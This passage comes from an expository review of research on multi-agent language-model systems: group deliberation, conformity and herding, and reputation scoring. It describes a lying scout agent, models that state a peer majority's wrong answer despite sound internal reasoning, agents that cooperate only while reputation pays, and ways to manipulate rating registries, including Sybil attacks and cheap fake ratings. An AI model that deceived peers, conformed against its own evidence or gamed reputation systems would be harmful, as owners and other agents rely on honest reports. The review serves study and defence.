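Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of episodes. Groups on the other models did so in only 17 to 36%, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the choice was easy. The hard part was getting agents to mention facts that only they knew, and to press them once the others seemed to agree.

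The low scores do not prove that discussion did harm. If each agent had voted on its own facts, the groups would probably have been wrong almost every time, although Anthropic does not report such a vote. The 85% result is clear evidence that discussion can find an answer that no voting rule would have. But when an owner can give all the facts to one agent, it is usually better to do that. Discussion is more useful when the facts don't fit in one agent's context, or when they belong to principals who won't share their files.

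### One scout that lies

In another of Anthropic's tests, the danger was that an agent would trust reports too readily. A listening agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, without seeing the routes itself. It relied on four scripted scouts, each of which saw part of the situation. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

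Anthropic compared each listener with two simple policies, trusting every report equally and ignoring a scout as soon as two others had contradicted it. Newer models generally came closer to the better policy. As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of Mythos 5's route choices stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

Anthropic concludes that adjusting agents' general level of trust cannot fix both failures. Making agents more sceptical of any report that stands alone would help the listener, because the scout that disagrees with the others is probably the liar, but it would hurt the group choosing a flat, where the others need to believe the agent with an unfamiliar fact. Making agents more trusting would have the opposite effects. Anthropic points out that human institutions set conditions on trust instead. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with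 an interest in the outcome but can still protect a lone witness.

The two tests also differ in whether other members could have seen the same information. When a scout lies about a road, other scouts who saw that road contradict it. When an agent reveals a new advantage of flat B, nobody contradicts it, because nobody else had that information. A listener could therefore distrust claims that other witnesses deny, and follow up claims that only one witness could make. This would work in both of Anthropic's tests, but a clever liar could lie only about things nobody else can see. The group would then need an outside check, or a record of how often that agent had been right.

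According to Anthropic, every model it tested understands in the abstract that sources have motives and that agreement is not necessarily evidence, but the models don't reliably act on this unless something prompts them to.

### Conformity and herding

An agent conforms when it changes its answer to match the others without learning anything that supports the change. Herding occurs when many agents conform in sequence, each adding to the apparent support that influences the next.

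In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people would sometimes misjudge the length of a line when everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports a similar result for AI. Models that did very well on a simple visual test when alone confidently gave wrong answers under peer pressure. The same pressure could lead them to adopt unsafe values.

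Conforming is often the right choice when an agent is unsure and its peers have good grounds for confidence. *Herd Behavior* (2025) found that agents switched answers most often when they had little confidence in their own answer and thought their peers were confident. When they saw the most persuasive peer answer, they switched 48% of the time on average, but their accuracy on factual tasks fell. Pitre and colleagues found that agents became more confident during discussion even when they were wrong, so confidence is a poor guide to whether an agent is right.

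Some models appear to work out the right answer and then give the group's wrong one. *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm's Wrong One*, from the newsletter alphasignalai, describes an experiment by Shehata and Li in which a single model read a text claiming that other named models had already agreed on a wrong answer. In one setting, the accuracy of its stated answers fell from 100% to 23%, while a score for the validity of its internal reasoning averaged 0.68. On another test, naming one other model as an auditor reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy from 98% to 10%, though there the model mostly stopped engaging with the task instead of copying the answer. The experiment used fixed texts with no live discussion, so it shows how much a claim of agreement alone can affect a model's answers, but not how often real groups go wrong this way.

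Shehata and Li (2026) also studied groups, in 36 experiments with 12,804 runs. When closely related models dominated a group, adding more agents to check the logic made wrong answers more stable and did not make right ones more likely. This is better understood as a regularity in their experiments than as a law, though they call it a law and say they have proved it.

Herding can also happen without discussion. In the original 2006 Music Lab experiment, people chose songs by unknown bands, and some of them could see how often others had downloaded each song. The counts made hits bigger and harder to predict. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the design with large populations of AI agents that recommended unfamiliar songs. When agents saw running counts of recommendations, the winners were extreme and unpredictable,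 and increasingly diverged from what agents preferred when they chose alone. The AI populations were generally far more prone to herding than people, and less able to correct themselves once a cascade had started.

Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, offer an explanation for why adding agents may not help. An agent may have access to hundreds of messages but attend closely to only a few. They show in a simplified model that if attention is narrow enough, the number of independent opinions the group really uses stays below a fixed limit however many agents join. By the standard formula for a weighted average, if opinion $i$ has weight $w_i$ and the weights add up to 1, the average is worth about $1/\sum_i w_i^2$ independent opinions. Suppose a hundred agents all give half their weight to one prominent post and spread the rest evenly over the other 99. Their hundred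 opinions are then worth about four independent ones, and a million agents' opinions weighted the same way would also be worth about four. In the model, wider attention solves this only if influence runs both ways between agents and all agents have the same number of connections.

Agents do not always follow one another, however. *The Troy Moment* (2026) examines groups of agents that share a message board while working on software tasks that turn out to be impossible. In the groups without planted messages, agents typically inspected the relevant code or test before they endorsed a peer's claim or changed course, and the board mostly spread evidence. In one group of mixed models, an agent noticed a contradiction in the task, a second checked it before raising the alarm, and a third checked it again before closing the task. These agents had code and tests to check, while agents recommending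 songs had nothing comparable, which may explain much of the difference.

### Formats that protect disagreement

Designers have tried several ways to keep agents from simply agreeing with one another during discussion, but they often combine these methods, which makes it hard to tell which ones work.

The evidence is strongest for having each agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's, so the first speaker cannot set the direction for everyone. Drafting separately helped the agents in Kaesberg and colleagues' experiments. But ordinary multi-agent debate also starts with private answers, so they don't prevent conformity in later rounds. Keeping them on record at least lets an owner see when discussion has changed the result and ask what new evidence justified the change.

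Assigning agents to dissent seems less effective. Pitre and colleagues found that giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect on how often groups failed. Instructions to criticise can also do harm, because an agent told to object will find an objection even when the answer is right. Nguyen and colleagues attribute some of the needless doubts in longer legal discussions to such instructions, including the objection that overturned a correct answer about management costs.

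Teams that mix different models may produce more real disagreement. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports that, in experiments with eight agents, teams combining GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 got the best results. GPT-4o stuck more closely to its direct observations, while GPT-5.4 considered other interpretations more.

*From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) describes the most elaborate format. One agent frames the problem, a second explores options, a third challenges them and a fourth combines the results. The four first submit proposals privately. After that, every message must be one of 14 types, such as "propose", "challenge", "bridge" (connect two positions) or "synthesise", and the software rejects any that don't fit. The agents revise the options and score them against agreed criteria. If they still disagree when the rounds run out, a fixed procedure picks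 the winning option. The final record contains the decision, the unanswered objections, a minority report, the next steps and the conditions for reopening the matter.

On the company website, for example, one agent could propose storing access rights for ten minutes, and another could object that removed employees might keep their access during that time. A third could suggest a compromise in which the site clears the stored rights whenever someone loses access. If the second agent still preferred no storage at all, the minority report would record that preference, and one condition for reopening the decision might be that a removed employee manages to read a page.

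Prakash tested the format on 45 tasks, with all agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 10 without being told which method had produced them.

| Method | All tasks | Hidden-profile tasks | Routine tasks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured deliberation | 8.24 | 9.56 | 5.39 | 237,565 |
| Free debate | 7.75 | 9.03 | 8.58 | 9,458 |
| Separate answers, judge picks the best | 8.78 | 9.30 | 8.86 | 31,987 |
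| One model, several attempts | 8.65 | 9.08 | 8.96 | 21,249 |
| One agent | 8.84 | 9.25 | 7.88 | 3,809 |

On the 40 non-routine tasks, structured deliberation beat free debate by 0.95 points (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.54), so structure seems to help when agents are going to debate anyway. Overall, though, a single agent did better than structured deliberation with about 1/62 of the tokens. Structured deliberation beat the single agent only on the hidden-profile tasks, by 0.31 points. There were only five of these, and the single agent saw the full problem, so they were a much milder test than Anthropic's.

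Prakash also removed parts of the format one at a time. The average score was 8.61 without the special roles, 8.32 without the typed moves, and 8.33 without the staged procedure for closing the discussion. The full version averaged only 8.24, but over all 45 tasks, including the routine ones it handled badly, while the other runs covered only 25. The lower score therefore doesn't show that the parts are harmful. But there is also no separate evidence that the typed moves or the roles help.

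The format produced a minority report 98% of the time and the other methods never did, which is unsurprising because only this format asks for one. The single agent's answers listed more risks (10.5 per task against 4.3) and more objections (7.3 against 3.8). Recording dissent could still help whoever revisits a decision, but Prakash did not test whether it leads to better decisions later.

Pitre and colleagues instead tried to predict when a group was about to settle on an answer too soon. Their program used only patterns such as disagreement, changes of answer and stated confidence. Its predictions were correct for 66% of debates, while never giving a warning would have been correct for 56%. The researchers have not shown that acting on the warnings improves the answers.

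In experiments by Pitre and colleagues, letting agents look up documents had a much larger effect than any change to the team. The failure rate on two tests that require combining facts fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference to the failure rate, and the correct answer lost more often when only a minority of agents held it.

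## Reputation: how a record of past conduct supports cooperation

An agent that deals with many others rarely has enough experience with each one to know which ones to help or believe. Reputation, a shared record or score of an agent's past conduct, provides some of the missing information.

Reputation is easy to confuse with three related ideas:

- Trust is one agent's expectation of how another will act. Two agents can read the same record and trust its subject to different degrees, perhaps because one has more to lose.
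- Identity is a matter of which agent this is. A verified name is no evidence that its bearer does good work.
- Certification is the result of a third party's test, usually before the agent starts work. Reputation comes from what happens afterwards.

*ERC-8004* is an Ethereum standard that lets agents from different organisations find and choose one another through a blockchain. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its separate registries for identity, reputation and validation. Validation can mean rerunning an agent's work or checking a cryptographic proof of it. The standard calls for stronger checks when the stakes are higher, so customer ratings might be enough for ordering a pizza but not for a medical diagnosis.

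According to *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026), reputation informs others and disciplines its subject. An Uber driver's rating helps passengers choose, and a driver whose rating falls too low may lose access to the app. A record can inform others even if its subject knows nothing about it, but it gives the subject a reason to behave well only if a bad record has consequences for them.

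### Helping those who have helped others

Two agents that meet repeatedly can cooperate through direct reciprocity, where each helps the other because it has received help in return. Agents that will never meet again need indirect reciprocity, where an agent helps those that have helped others.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, studied how reputation supports cooperation using a simple game. In each round, players pair up at random, and one player in each pair, the donor, can give the other a benefit $b$ at a smaller cost $c$ to itself. Everyone gains if all donors give, but a donor that refuses avoids the cost, and its partner never gets a chance to retaliate.

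Other players can retaliate if they know what the donor did. Suppose nearly everyone is a "discriminator", who helps unless it knows that its partner refused when last in the donor's role. Let $q$ be the chance that a donor knows its partner's record. A defector, who always refuses, saves $c$ each time it is the donor. Once it has a bad record, it loses the benefit whenever a donor recognises it, an average loss of $qb$ each time it is the recipient. Players take the two roles equally often, so defecting fails to pay in the long run only if

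$$q > \frac{c}{b}.$$

With $c = 1$ and $b = 4$, donors must know their partner's record more than a quarter of the time for cooperation to last. If they know it half the time, a defector saves 1 per refusal but loses 2 on average each time it needs help. If they know it only a fifth of the time, the average loss is 0.8, so refusing leaves it better off.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. The game must also last long enough, because a defector starts with a clean record and profits until somebody sees it refuse. Nowak and Sigmund show that the average number of rounds must exceed $(bq+c)/(bq-c)$, which in the same example is 3 if $q$ is 0.5 and 11 if $q$ is 0.3. Discriminators must also be common enough at the start, or defectors win.

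It is harder to know everyone's record in a large group. In simulations where about ten players saw each act, cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100. Software agents can avoid this problem by using a shared log that they can all read, as long as its entries are accurate.

### Why the last act is not enough

When a record shows only whether an agent helped or refused, agents that rely on it can punish the wrong agents. Suppose agent A refuses everyone, and agent B therefore refuses A. B's record now shows a refusal, so C refuses B, and D then refuses C, even though B, C and D all meant to cooperate. B could have kept a clean record by helping A, but then A would have gone unpunished.

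*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes a remedy called standing. Everyone starts in good standing, and a donor loses it by refusing to help a recipient who is also in good standing. Refusing to help someone in bad standing does not change the donor's standing. The table compares standing with scoring, which depends only on the act, and with a stricter norm called judging, by showing the reputation that a donor in good standing has after each act.

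| Donor's act | Scoring | Standing | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005) reviews Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search of 4,096 strategies, each of which combines one of 256 ways to judge an act from the act itself and both players' reputations with one of 16 ways to act on those reputations. Only eight strategies sustain cooperation and also resist invasion by every other strategy. All of these "leading eight" distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. Standing and judging are among them, but scoring isn't.

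These norms need more information. To decide whether B's refusal was justified, C has to know A's standing at the time, which depends on how A treated its earlier partners. Observers may also disagree about A's standing, and if C wrongly believes it is good, B's refusal looks like an offence. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites work from 2018 in which the leading eight can lose their stability once observers have different information. People also don't seem to count on others to understand a justified refusal. In one experiment in the 2005 review, players who had refused a defector were more generous in the next round, as if to repair their image.

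### Agents that gossip

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents can sustain indirect reciprocity without a central scorekeeper. The agents played the donation game under instructions to maximise their own long-term payoff. No pair met twice, and only the two players saw what the donor did. The recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from approving to critical. Before each decision, a donor could read all earlier messages and its notes on its own experience.

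If agents know which round is the last, none of them has a reason to give anything in that round, because reputation won't matter afterwards. They then have no reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the first round. In a game with no known end, if agents care enough about future payoffs, gossip makes cooperation an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. Every agent refusing to give is also an equilibrium, so only an experiment can show which one the agents reach.

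The table gives the percentage of decisions in which donors gave, in a game with no known end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model, and for most of them the effect is far too large to be chance. The results for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen varied between the five runs, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points, so some of their groups probably cooperated almost fully while cooperation collapsed in others. The games were also short. Agents that always gave ended with an image score of 4, so each had only four chances to give.

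If the agents knew when the game would end, the reasoning models mostly refused to give even with gossip, while some chat models kept giving. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more sensitive to incentives, rather than less cooperative. This sensitivity has a drawback for an agent's owner, because an agent that behaves well only to protect its reputation may stop when it has no future jobs to lose.

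A written message can explain that a donor refused a known defector, which scoring leaves out. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which number was good. Even then, several models did worse than with full messages.

When a player always refused to give, agents gave it less and less as reports about it accumulated. With most models, the agents earned more than two colluding defectors who praised each other and slandered everyone else.

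The gossip game doesn't separate an agent's response to its partner's reputation from its concern for its own reputation. *SODE* (2026) proposes testing the two separately in one-time meetings between strangers. One test varies the partner's public score, and the other varies whether anyone will see what the agent does.

### All good, help; one bad, halt

In a group, an agent often can't help one member without helping the rest. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this with three players who can each pay 1 into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor $R$, and all three share it equally. With $R = 2$, three contributors each gain 1. If one of them keeps its money instead, it gains 4/3 and the two contributors gain 1/3 each.

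A player can base its choice on whether its own reputation is good or bad and on how many of its two partners have good reputations. This gives six situations and $2^6$ ways to act. A norm specifies whether contributing and withholding each count as good or bad in each situation, so there are $2^{12}$ norms. Wei and colleagues checked all $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ combinations of norms and ways to act, allowing for occasional errors in acting and judging.

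The best 128 combinations kept more than 90% of the gains from perfect cooperation and remained stable even when $R$ was only 1.1. In all of them, players contribute when both partners have good reputations, but a player in good standing withholds when exactly one partner has a bad reputation. Wei and colleagues call this rule "all good, help; one bad, halt". It is stricter than the obvious extension of the two-player norms, which would be to stop only when every partner has a bad reputation. Stopping early keeps the first free rider from profiting. Groups with two bad members then become so rare that the norm's rule for them hardly matters.

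Strictness can also leave a population stuck with bad reputations. In 12 of the 128 combinations, recovering from a bad reputation is so hard that there is a tipping point. Once good reputations become scarce, nearly everyone ends up with a bad one and cooperation collapses. Wei and colleagues recommend giving players a fair chance to regain good standing and limiting false accusations.

In late 2025, Wei and colleagues also asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether particular acts in this game were acceptable. Given only the basic facts, both models approved of most contributions and disapproved of most refusals, much as scoring does. After reading background on justified refusal, the models were more willing to accept withholding from two bad partners. When exactly one partner was bad, they accepted it only in a minority of cases. The researchers conclude that current models are too forgiving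 to be reliable judges of reputation.

This finding concerns only how two models judged acts, since neither played the game. They also condemned players who rightly refused to reward a free rider, which was too harsh. The strict rule is best in a very large population where free riders are rare and everyone agrees on reputations. But five agents that share a codebase could lose a lot of work if they halted whenever one of them had an undeserved bad mark.

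### From ratings to a score

These models label each agent good or bad, which hides how much evidence there is. Beta reputation, which Jøsang and Ismail introduced in 2002, instead counts good and bad outcomes and starts each count at one. After $g$ good outcomes and $f$ failures, the score is

$$\mu = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = 1+g, \quad \beta = 1+f.$$

An agent with eight good outcomes and two bad ones moves from (1, 1) to (9, 3), which gives a score of 9/12 = 0.75. A newcomer starts at 0.5, and a single failure can't reduce that score to zero. The score estimates the chance that the next outcome will be good, assuming that chance stays the same.

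An agent with two good outcomes and no failures also scores 3/4 = 0.75, but on much weaker evidence. The uncertainty is the standard deviation of the Beta distribution,

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}},$$

which is 0.12 for the agent with ten outcomes and 0.19 for the agent with two.

Old evidence may also mislead if an agent has changed. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the score in which evidence loses half its weight every three days. After three days, eight good outcomes and two bad ones count as four and one, so the score is 5/7, or 0.71. If the agent then fails three times, its score falls to 5/10, or 0.50. Without the fading, it would be 9/15, or 0.60. An agent that nobody rates for a month returns to almost exactly 0.5.

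Chard and colleagues also pull scores towards 0.5 when there is little evidence. If $n$ is the weight of the evidence that remains, their confidence in the score is $C = n/(n+3)$, and the published score is

$$C\mu + (1-C)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Of the two agents at 0.75, the one with ten fresh outcomes gets 0.69 and the one with two gets 0.60.

### Trust passed along a network

Basic Beta reputation doesn't consider how reliable each rater is. EigenTrust, a method from 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to raters whom others trust. Each agent divides one unit of trust among the others in proportion to its good experiences with them. If $s_{ij}$ is the share that agent $i$ gives agent $j$, the overall scores satisfy

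$$t_j = \sum_i s_{ij}\,t_i.$$

An agent's score is therefore the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the giver's own score. Suppose three agents divide their trust like this:

| | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| From B | 1 | – | 0 |
| From C | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |

A program can start with a score of 1/3 for each agent and apply the formula repeatedly. The scores for A, B and C become 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 after one step, and 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25 after two. They settle at 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9, or about 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. C ends up with more than it had after the first step because that step counts all raters equally, while later steps give more weight to A, C's only supporter and the most trusted of the three agents.

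The full method also reserves some weight for agents that the designer trusts from the start, which limits how much false identities can gain by praising one another. *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (2025) applies a similar idea to payments between agents. It treats each payment as an endorsement whose strength depends on the payer's reputation, the amount and the time.

EigenTrust scores always add up to one, so they rank agents without showing how reliable any of them is. Even if every agent did poor work, one could still rank first. The method also assumes that agents that do good work judge others well, which may be false of an agent that writes code quickly but never tests anyone's.

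### Cairn, a shared memory of tools and agents

In September 2026, Chard and colleagues described Cairn, a working service in which agents rate tools, data sources and one another. An agent looks up a tool's reputation, uses the tool and then rates it from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless). A rating based on inspection alone counts half as much as one based on use. The rater can add written reasons and separate marks for qualities such as accuracy, cost and safety. An add-on for Claude Code can rate tools automatically by passing each tool call and part of the result to a small model. Content that contains orders to the agent gets a 0.

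Cairn computes its scores with the fading and confidence formulas above. A single rating of zero lowers a new tool's score only from 0.5 to 0.458, so one hostile rater has little effect. The formulas also limit the scores of tools that few agents use. A tool that gets one perfect rating a day never rises above about 0.72, because old ratings fade while new ones arrive. A middling score may therefore mean that a tool is mediocre, or that it is excellent but rarely used.

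Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations, each with 100 random starts. When agents gave wrong answers at a fixed rate, their final scores differed from their true accuracy by only 0.017 on average. The system caught 95% of the agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad. Dishonest raters did little harm until they approached half of the population, when the scores abruptly failed.

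How well Cairn identified persistent liars depended on how agents chose their partners. When they chose at random, its F1 (a measure that penalises both missed liars and false accusations) was a perfect 1.00. When they favoured partners with higher scores, F1 was 0.94. When they dealt only with agents that had a score of at least 0.5 and enough confidence, F1 fell to 0.07, because nobody dealt with the suspects and the system got no new evidence against them. A system that excludes agents with low scores therefore needs another way to keep testing them, such as harmless trial tasks.

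Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's search function on 894 real task descriptions to see whether it could find the tool or source that an agent had used. The right one came first 36% of the time and was among the top five 65% of the time. The top-five rate was 34% for entries with mostly bad ratings and 72% for the rest, because complaints resemble task descriptions less than success stories do. An agent that searches by task may therefore miss a warning it needs.

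Chard and colleagues also had a model rate three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. About 73% of the commenters averaged above 0.65, and 10% averaged below 0.35. These ratings barely correlated with the commenters' upvotes (0.03) or with karma, the site's measure of standing (0.02). A second model's ratings of 3,306 comments correlated strongly with the first model's (0.85).

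Chard and colleagues conclude that the ratings capture trustworthiness that popularity does not. But they had no independent measure of which agents were trustworthy, and two language models can agree because they share a bias. The low-rated comments were mostly lazy or self-promoting, so the ratings may measure writing quality more than how trustworthy the agent is.

### What a reputation belongs to when an agent changes

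All these scores assume that the agent that earned the record is the one that will do the next job. Hu and colleagues argue that language-model agents break this assumption. A reputation attaches to what they call the container, such as a name, a web address or a digital wallet. Conduct depends on the configuration, which includes the model, instructions, tools and memory. An owner can change the configuration without changing the container, and the effect on the record depends on the change:

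- If the owner moves the agent to a new model, the record describes how a different system behaved.
- If the owner wipes its memory, the agent keeps most of its general ability but loses whatever it learned from past mistakes. Hu and colleagues imagine telling an agent that it has been punished. It may express regret and promise to reform, but the lesson disappears when its context is reset.
- If the owner copies the agent, the original's record is good evidence about the copy at first. It becomes weaker evidence as the two gather different memories or somebody edits one of them.

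Hu and colleagues list eight conditions for reputation to work. An agent must persist, behave consistently, meet others repeatedly, remember, and act where others can observe it. It must also feel harmed by sanctions and find it hard to take on a new identity. Finally, members of the community must learn from seeing others punished. Hu and colleagues argue that all eight conditions ultimately depend on having a body, and that reputation is therefore "structurally inapplicable" to AI agents.

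One objection is that companies have reputations but no bodies. Hu and colleagues reply that a company's reputation rests on people who can lose money, jobs or their freedom. By the same reasoning, an agent's owner could be held responsible for what the agent does. Hu and colleagues accept that this works today, but expect it to fail as chains of delegation grow longer and some agents run without an owner.

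Their conclusion is too strong. A dataset's ratings are useful if its past quality predicts its future quality, even though a dataset can't feel a penalty. Deterrence doesn't require suffering either. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, discriminators spread because they earn more, and an owner who copied well-rated agents and retired badly rated ones would have a similar effect. The agents in the gossip experiment gave more when their future income depended on it, whether or not they felt anything.

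Continuity is a harder problem to dismiss. Hu and colleagues note that an existing reputation system for simulated agents works with fixed identities and stable configurations. A company can maintain those conditions for its own five reviewers, but a buyer in an open market can't assume that a stranger has.

Hu and colleagues discuss configuration binding as one remedy. It uses cryptography to tie an agent's identity to its model, instructions, tools and memory, and any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the reputation. It is hard to decide which changes should count. An agent's memory grows with every action, so a strict rule would constantly erase the record, while a loose one could miss an edit that greatly changes how the agent behaves.

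A partial discount may work better than a full reset. Suppose an agent has 80 good outcomes and 20 bad ones when its owner installs a new model, and others then count each old outcome as a tenth of a new one. The agent starts again at (9, 3), with a score of 0.75. If the new model fails five times in a row, the score drops to 9/17, or 0.53. It would be 0.76 with the old record at full weight and 0.14 after a full reset. The right discount depends on how similarly the two models behave on the task in question.

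Others can discount an agent's past record after a model change only if they know about the change, so it makes sense to keep a separate record for the owner, including whether it announces new models promptly. The owner's record can remain useful after an upgrade, and it gives the owner a reason to be open about the next one. This doesn't help when nobody can identify an agent's owner.

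## Manipulated reputations and reputation-weighted votes

Once a good score brings work or influence, agents and their owners have a reason to fake one. Most defences against this also disadvantage honest newcomers.

### Four ways to mislead a score

In a Sybil attack, one operator uses many false identities to praise its main agent or outvote everyone else. The usual defence is to give new identities very little influence. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a protocol for shared knowledge bases in which newcomers have the minimum voting weight, can't review other agents' work and face closer checks on their own contributions. If a newcomer's vote counts for a twentieth of a trusted agent's, an attacker needs twenty new identities to match one trusted agent. But Johnson points out that an operator can create thousands of agents at almost no cost. A registration fee would make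 this more expensive, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no scoring rule that treats all identities alike can rule out profitable Sybil attacks (cited in Xia and Wang, 2026, *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*). EigenTrust can avoid this limitation by favouring agents that the designer trusts from the start, but a newcomer then needs approval from someone connected to those agents.

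Whitewashing means abandoning an identity with a bad reputation for a new one. Under Beta reputation, an agent with two good outcomes and eight bad ones scores 0.25, and registering under a new identity resets its score to 0.5. A designer can remove this incentive by giving every newcomer the lowest possible score, but the system then treats honest newcomers like known cheats until they build a record.

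Agents can also trade good ratings, whether or not they have done business with each other. To prevent this, a registry can count only ratings that come with proof of a real transaction, and discount groups whose members mostly rate one another. But a newcomer then can't get any rating until it has a paying customer, and the registry may mistake a small honest community for a group trading ratings. Agents can also rely less on public scores. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each agent keeps its own estimate of how reliable its peers are. Traded ratings then have less effect, but a newcomer has to prove itself to many peers separately.

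Finally, an agent can behave well until the stakes are high. Suppose it completes 99 small orders honestly, then takes payment for a very large one without delivering it. Its Beta score falls only from 0.990 to 0.980, because the formula counts the theft as one bad outcome regardless of the amount. Buyers can protect themselves by limiting an agent to jobs not much larger than those it has already done, or by inspecting its current work whatever its score. The limit keeps capable newcomers on small jobs for a long time, while inspection takes the buyer time and money on every job.

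### Ratings on a public registry

Xiong and colleagues looked for such manipulation in ERC-8004, the public standard for finding and rating agents. They collected its records on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the launch on 29 January 2026 to 13 May.

The standard's identity registry gives each agent a token that points to a file describing the agent and its services. Owners can transfer these tokens, so an agent's name can pass to a new owner. The reputation registry stores ratings, each consisting of a number and two free-form labels for what it measures. Nobody had deployed the third registry, for validation, on the main networks during the study, so the standard's strongest intended safeguard was missing.

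| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The paper's abstract calls the services in the second row "live", but the analysis checked only whether an agent's file declared a service, so the share that would answer a request could be lower. Many of the other registrations are empty placeholders, which aren't necessarily a sign of fraud. One platform registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

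To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced which account had first put money into each reviewer's account, and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to a common source. Shared funding suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, since one service can fund many unrelated customers. But the largest groups also went through long lists of agents giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks much more like automation than independent opinion. The number of reviewers behind the percentages also varies widely. BNB Smart Chain had only 76 reviewers, so about 45 flagged accounts produced 96% of its ratings.

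Among agents that still had some ratings after the flagged reviews were removed, those reviews had raised the typical score on Ethereum by 11 points but lowered the typical score on BNB Smart Chain by 9.

Manipulation is cheap because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average. Suppose an agent has $n$ ratings with average $m$, and the highest possible rating is $v$. The number of top ratings needed to lift the average to a target $\tau$ is

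$$k = \left\lceil n\,\frac{\tau - m}{v - \tau} \right\rceil.$$

An agent with four ratings averaging 80 out of 100 can reach 90 with four false ratings, which cost about one cent on Base. The typical agent in the study needed only one false rating. The registry accepts almost any number, so an attacker isn't limited to ratings between 0 and 100. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce the most-reviewed agent's average from 99.9, across 1,552 ratings, to zero.

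The ratings would be hard to interpret even if everyone were honest. Some reviewers entered a score out of 5, others a score out of 100, and others revenue in dollars. Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there normally use.

It is unclear how much harm this did. The typical agent on Base had received about $0.70 in payments, which is 259 times the cost of a false rating but still very little money. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether false ratings led anyone to lose money. The standard's designers warned against using the raw average and expected other services to filter the reviewers, but the filtering systems they had in mind do not yet exist.

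Xiong and colleagues propose six repairs:

- Define one test of whether an agent is live, and hide those that fail it.
- Give each label a fixed unit and range.
- Replace the average with a median or similar measure, and cap each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- Tie each rating to a payment or task that others can verify.
- Make influence cost more when more money depends on the score, for example through a deposit that a dishonest reviewer would lose.
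- Limit influence per principal instead of per account, using shared funding to group accounts.

Nobody has tested these repairs together, and some are weaker than they look. An owner can pay its own agent through a second account, get the money back and use the payment as proof of business. Unless the registry recognises that both accounts have the same owner, the owner can meet the requirement for only the transaction fees. Deposits are harder to evade, but they favour reviewers with money to lock up.

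### The case for giving reputable agents more votes

Equal voting wastes information when some voters are known to be better than others. In the earlier example of one agent that is right 90% of the time and two that are right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. If the strong agent has more than half of the total weight, the group follows it and is right 90% of the time. On yes-or-no questions where voters err independently, the most accurate weight for an agent that is right with probability $p$ is

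$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

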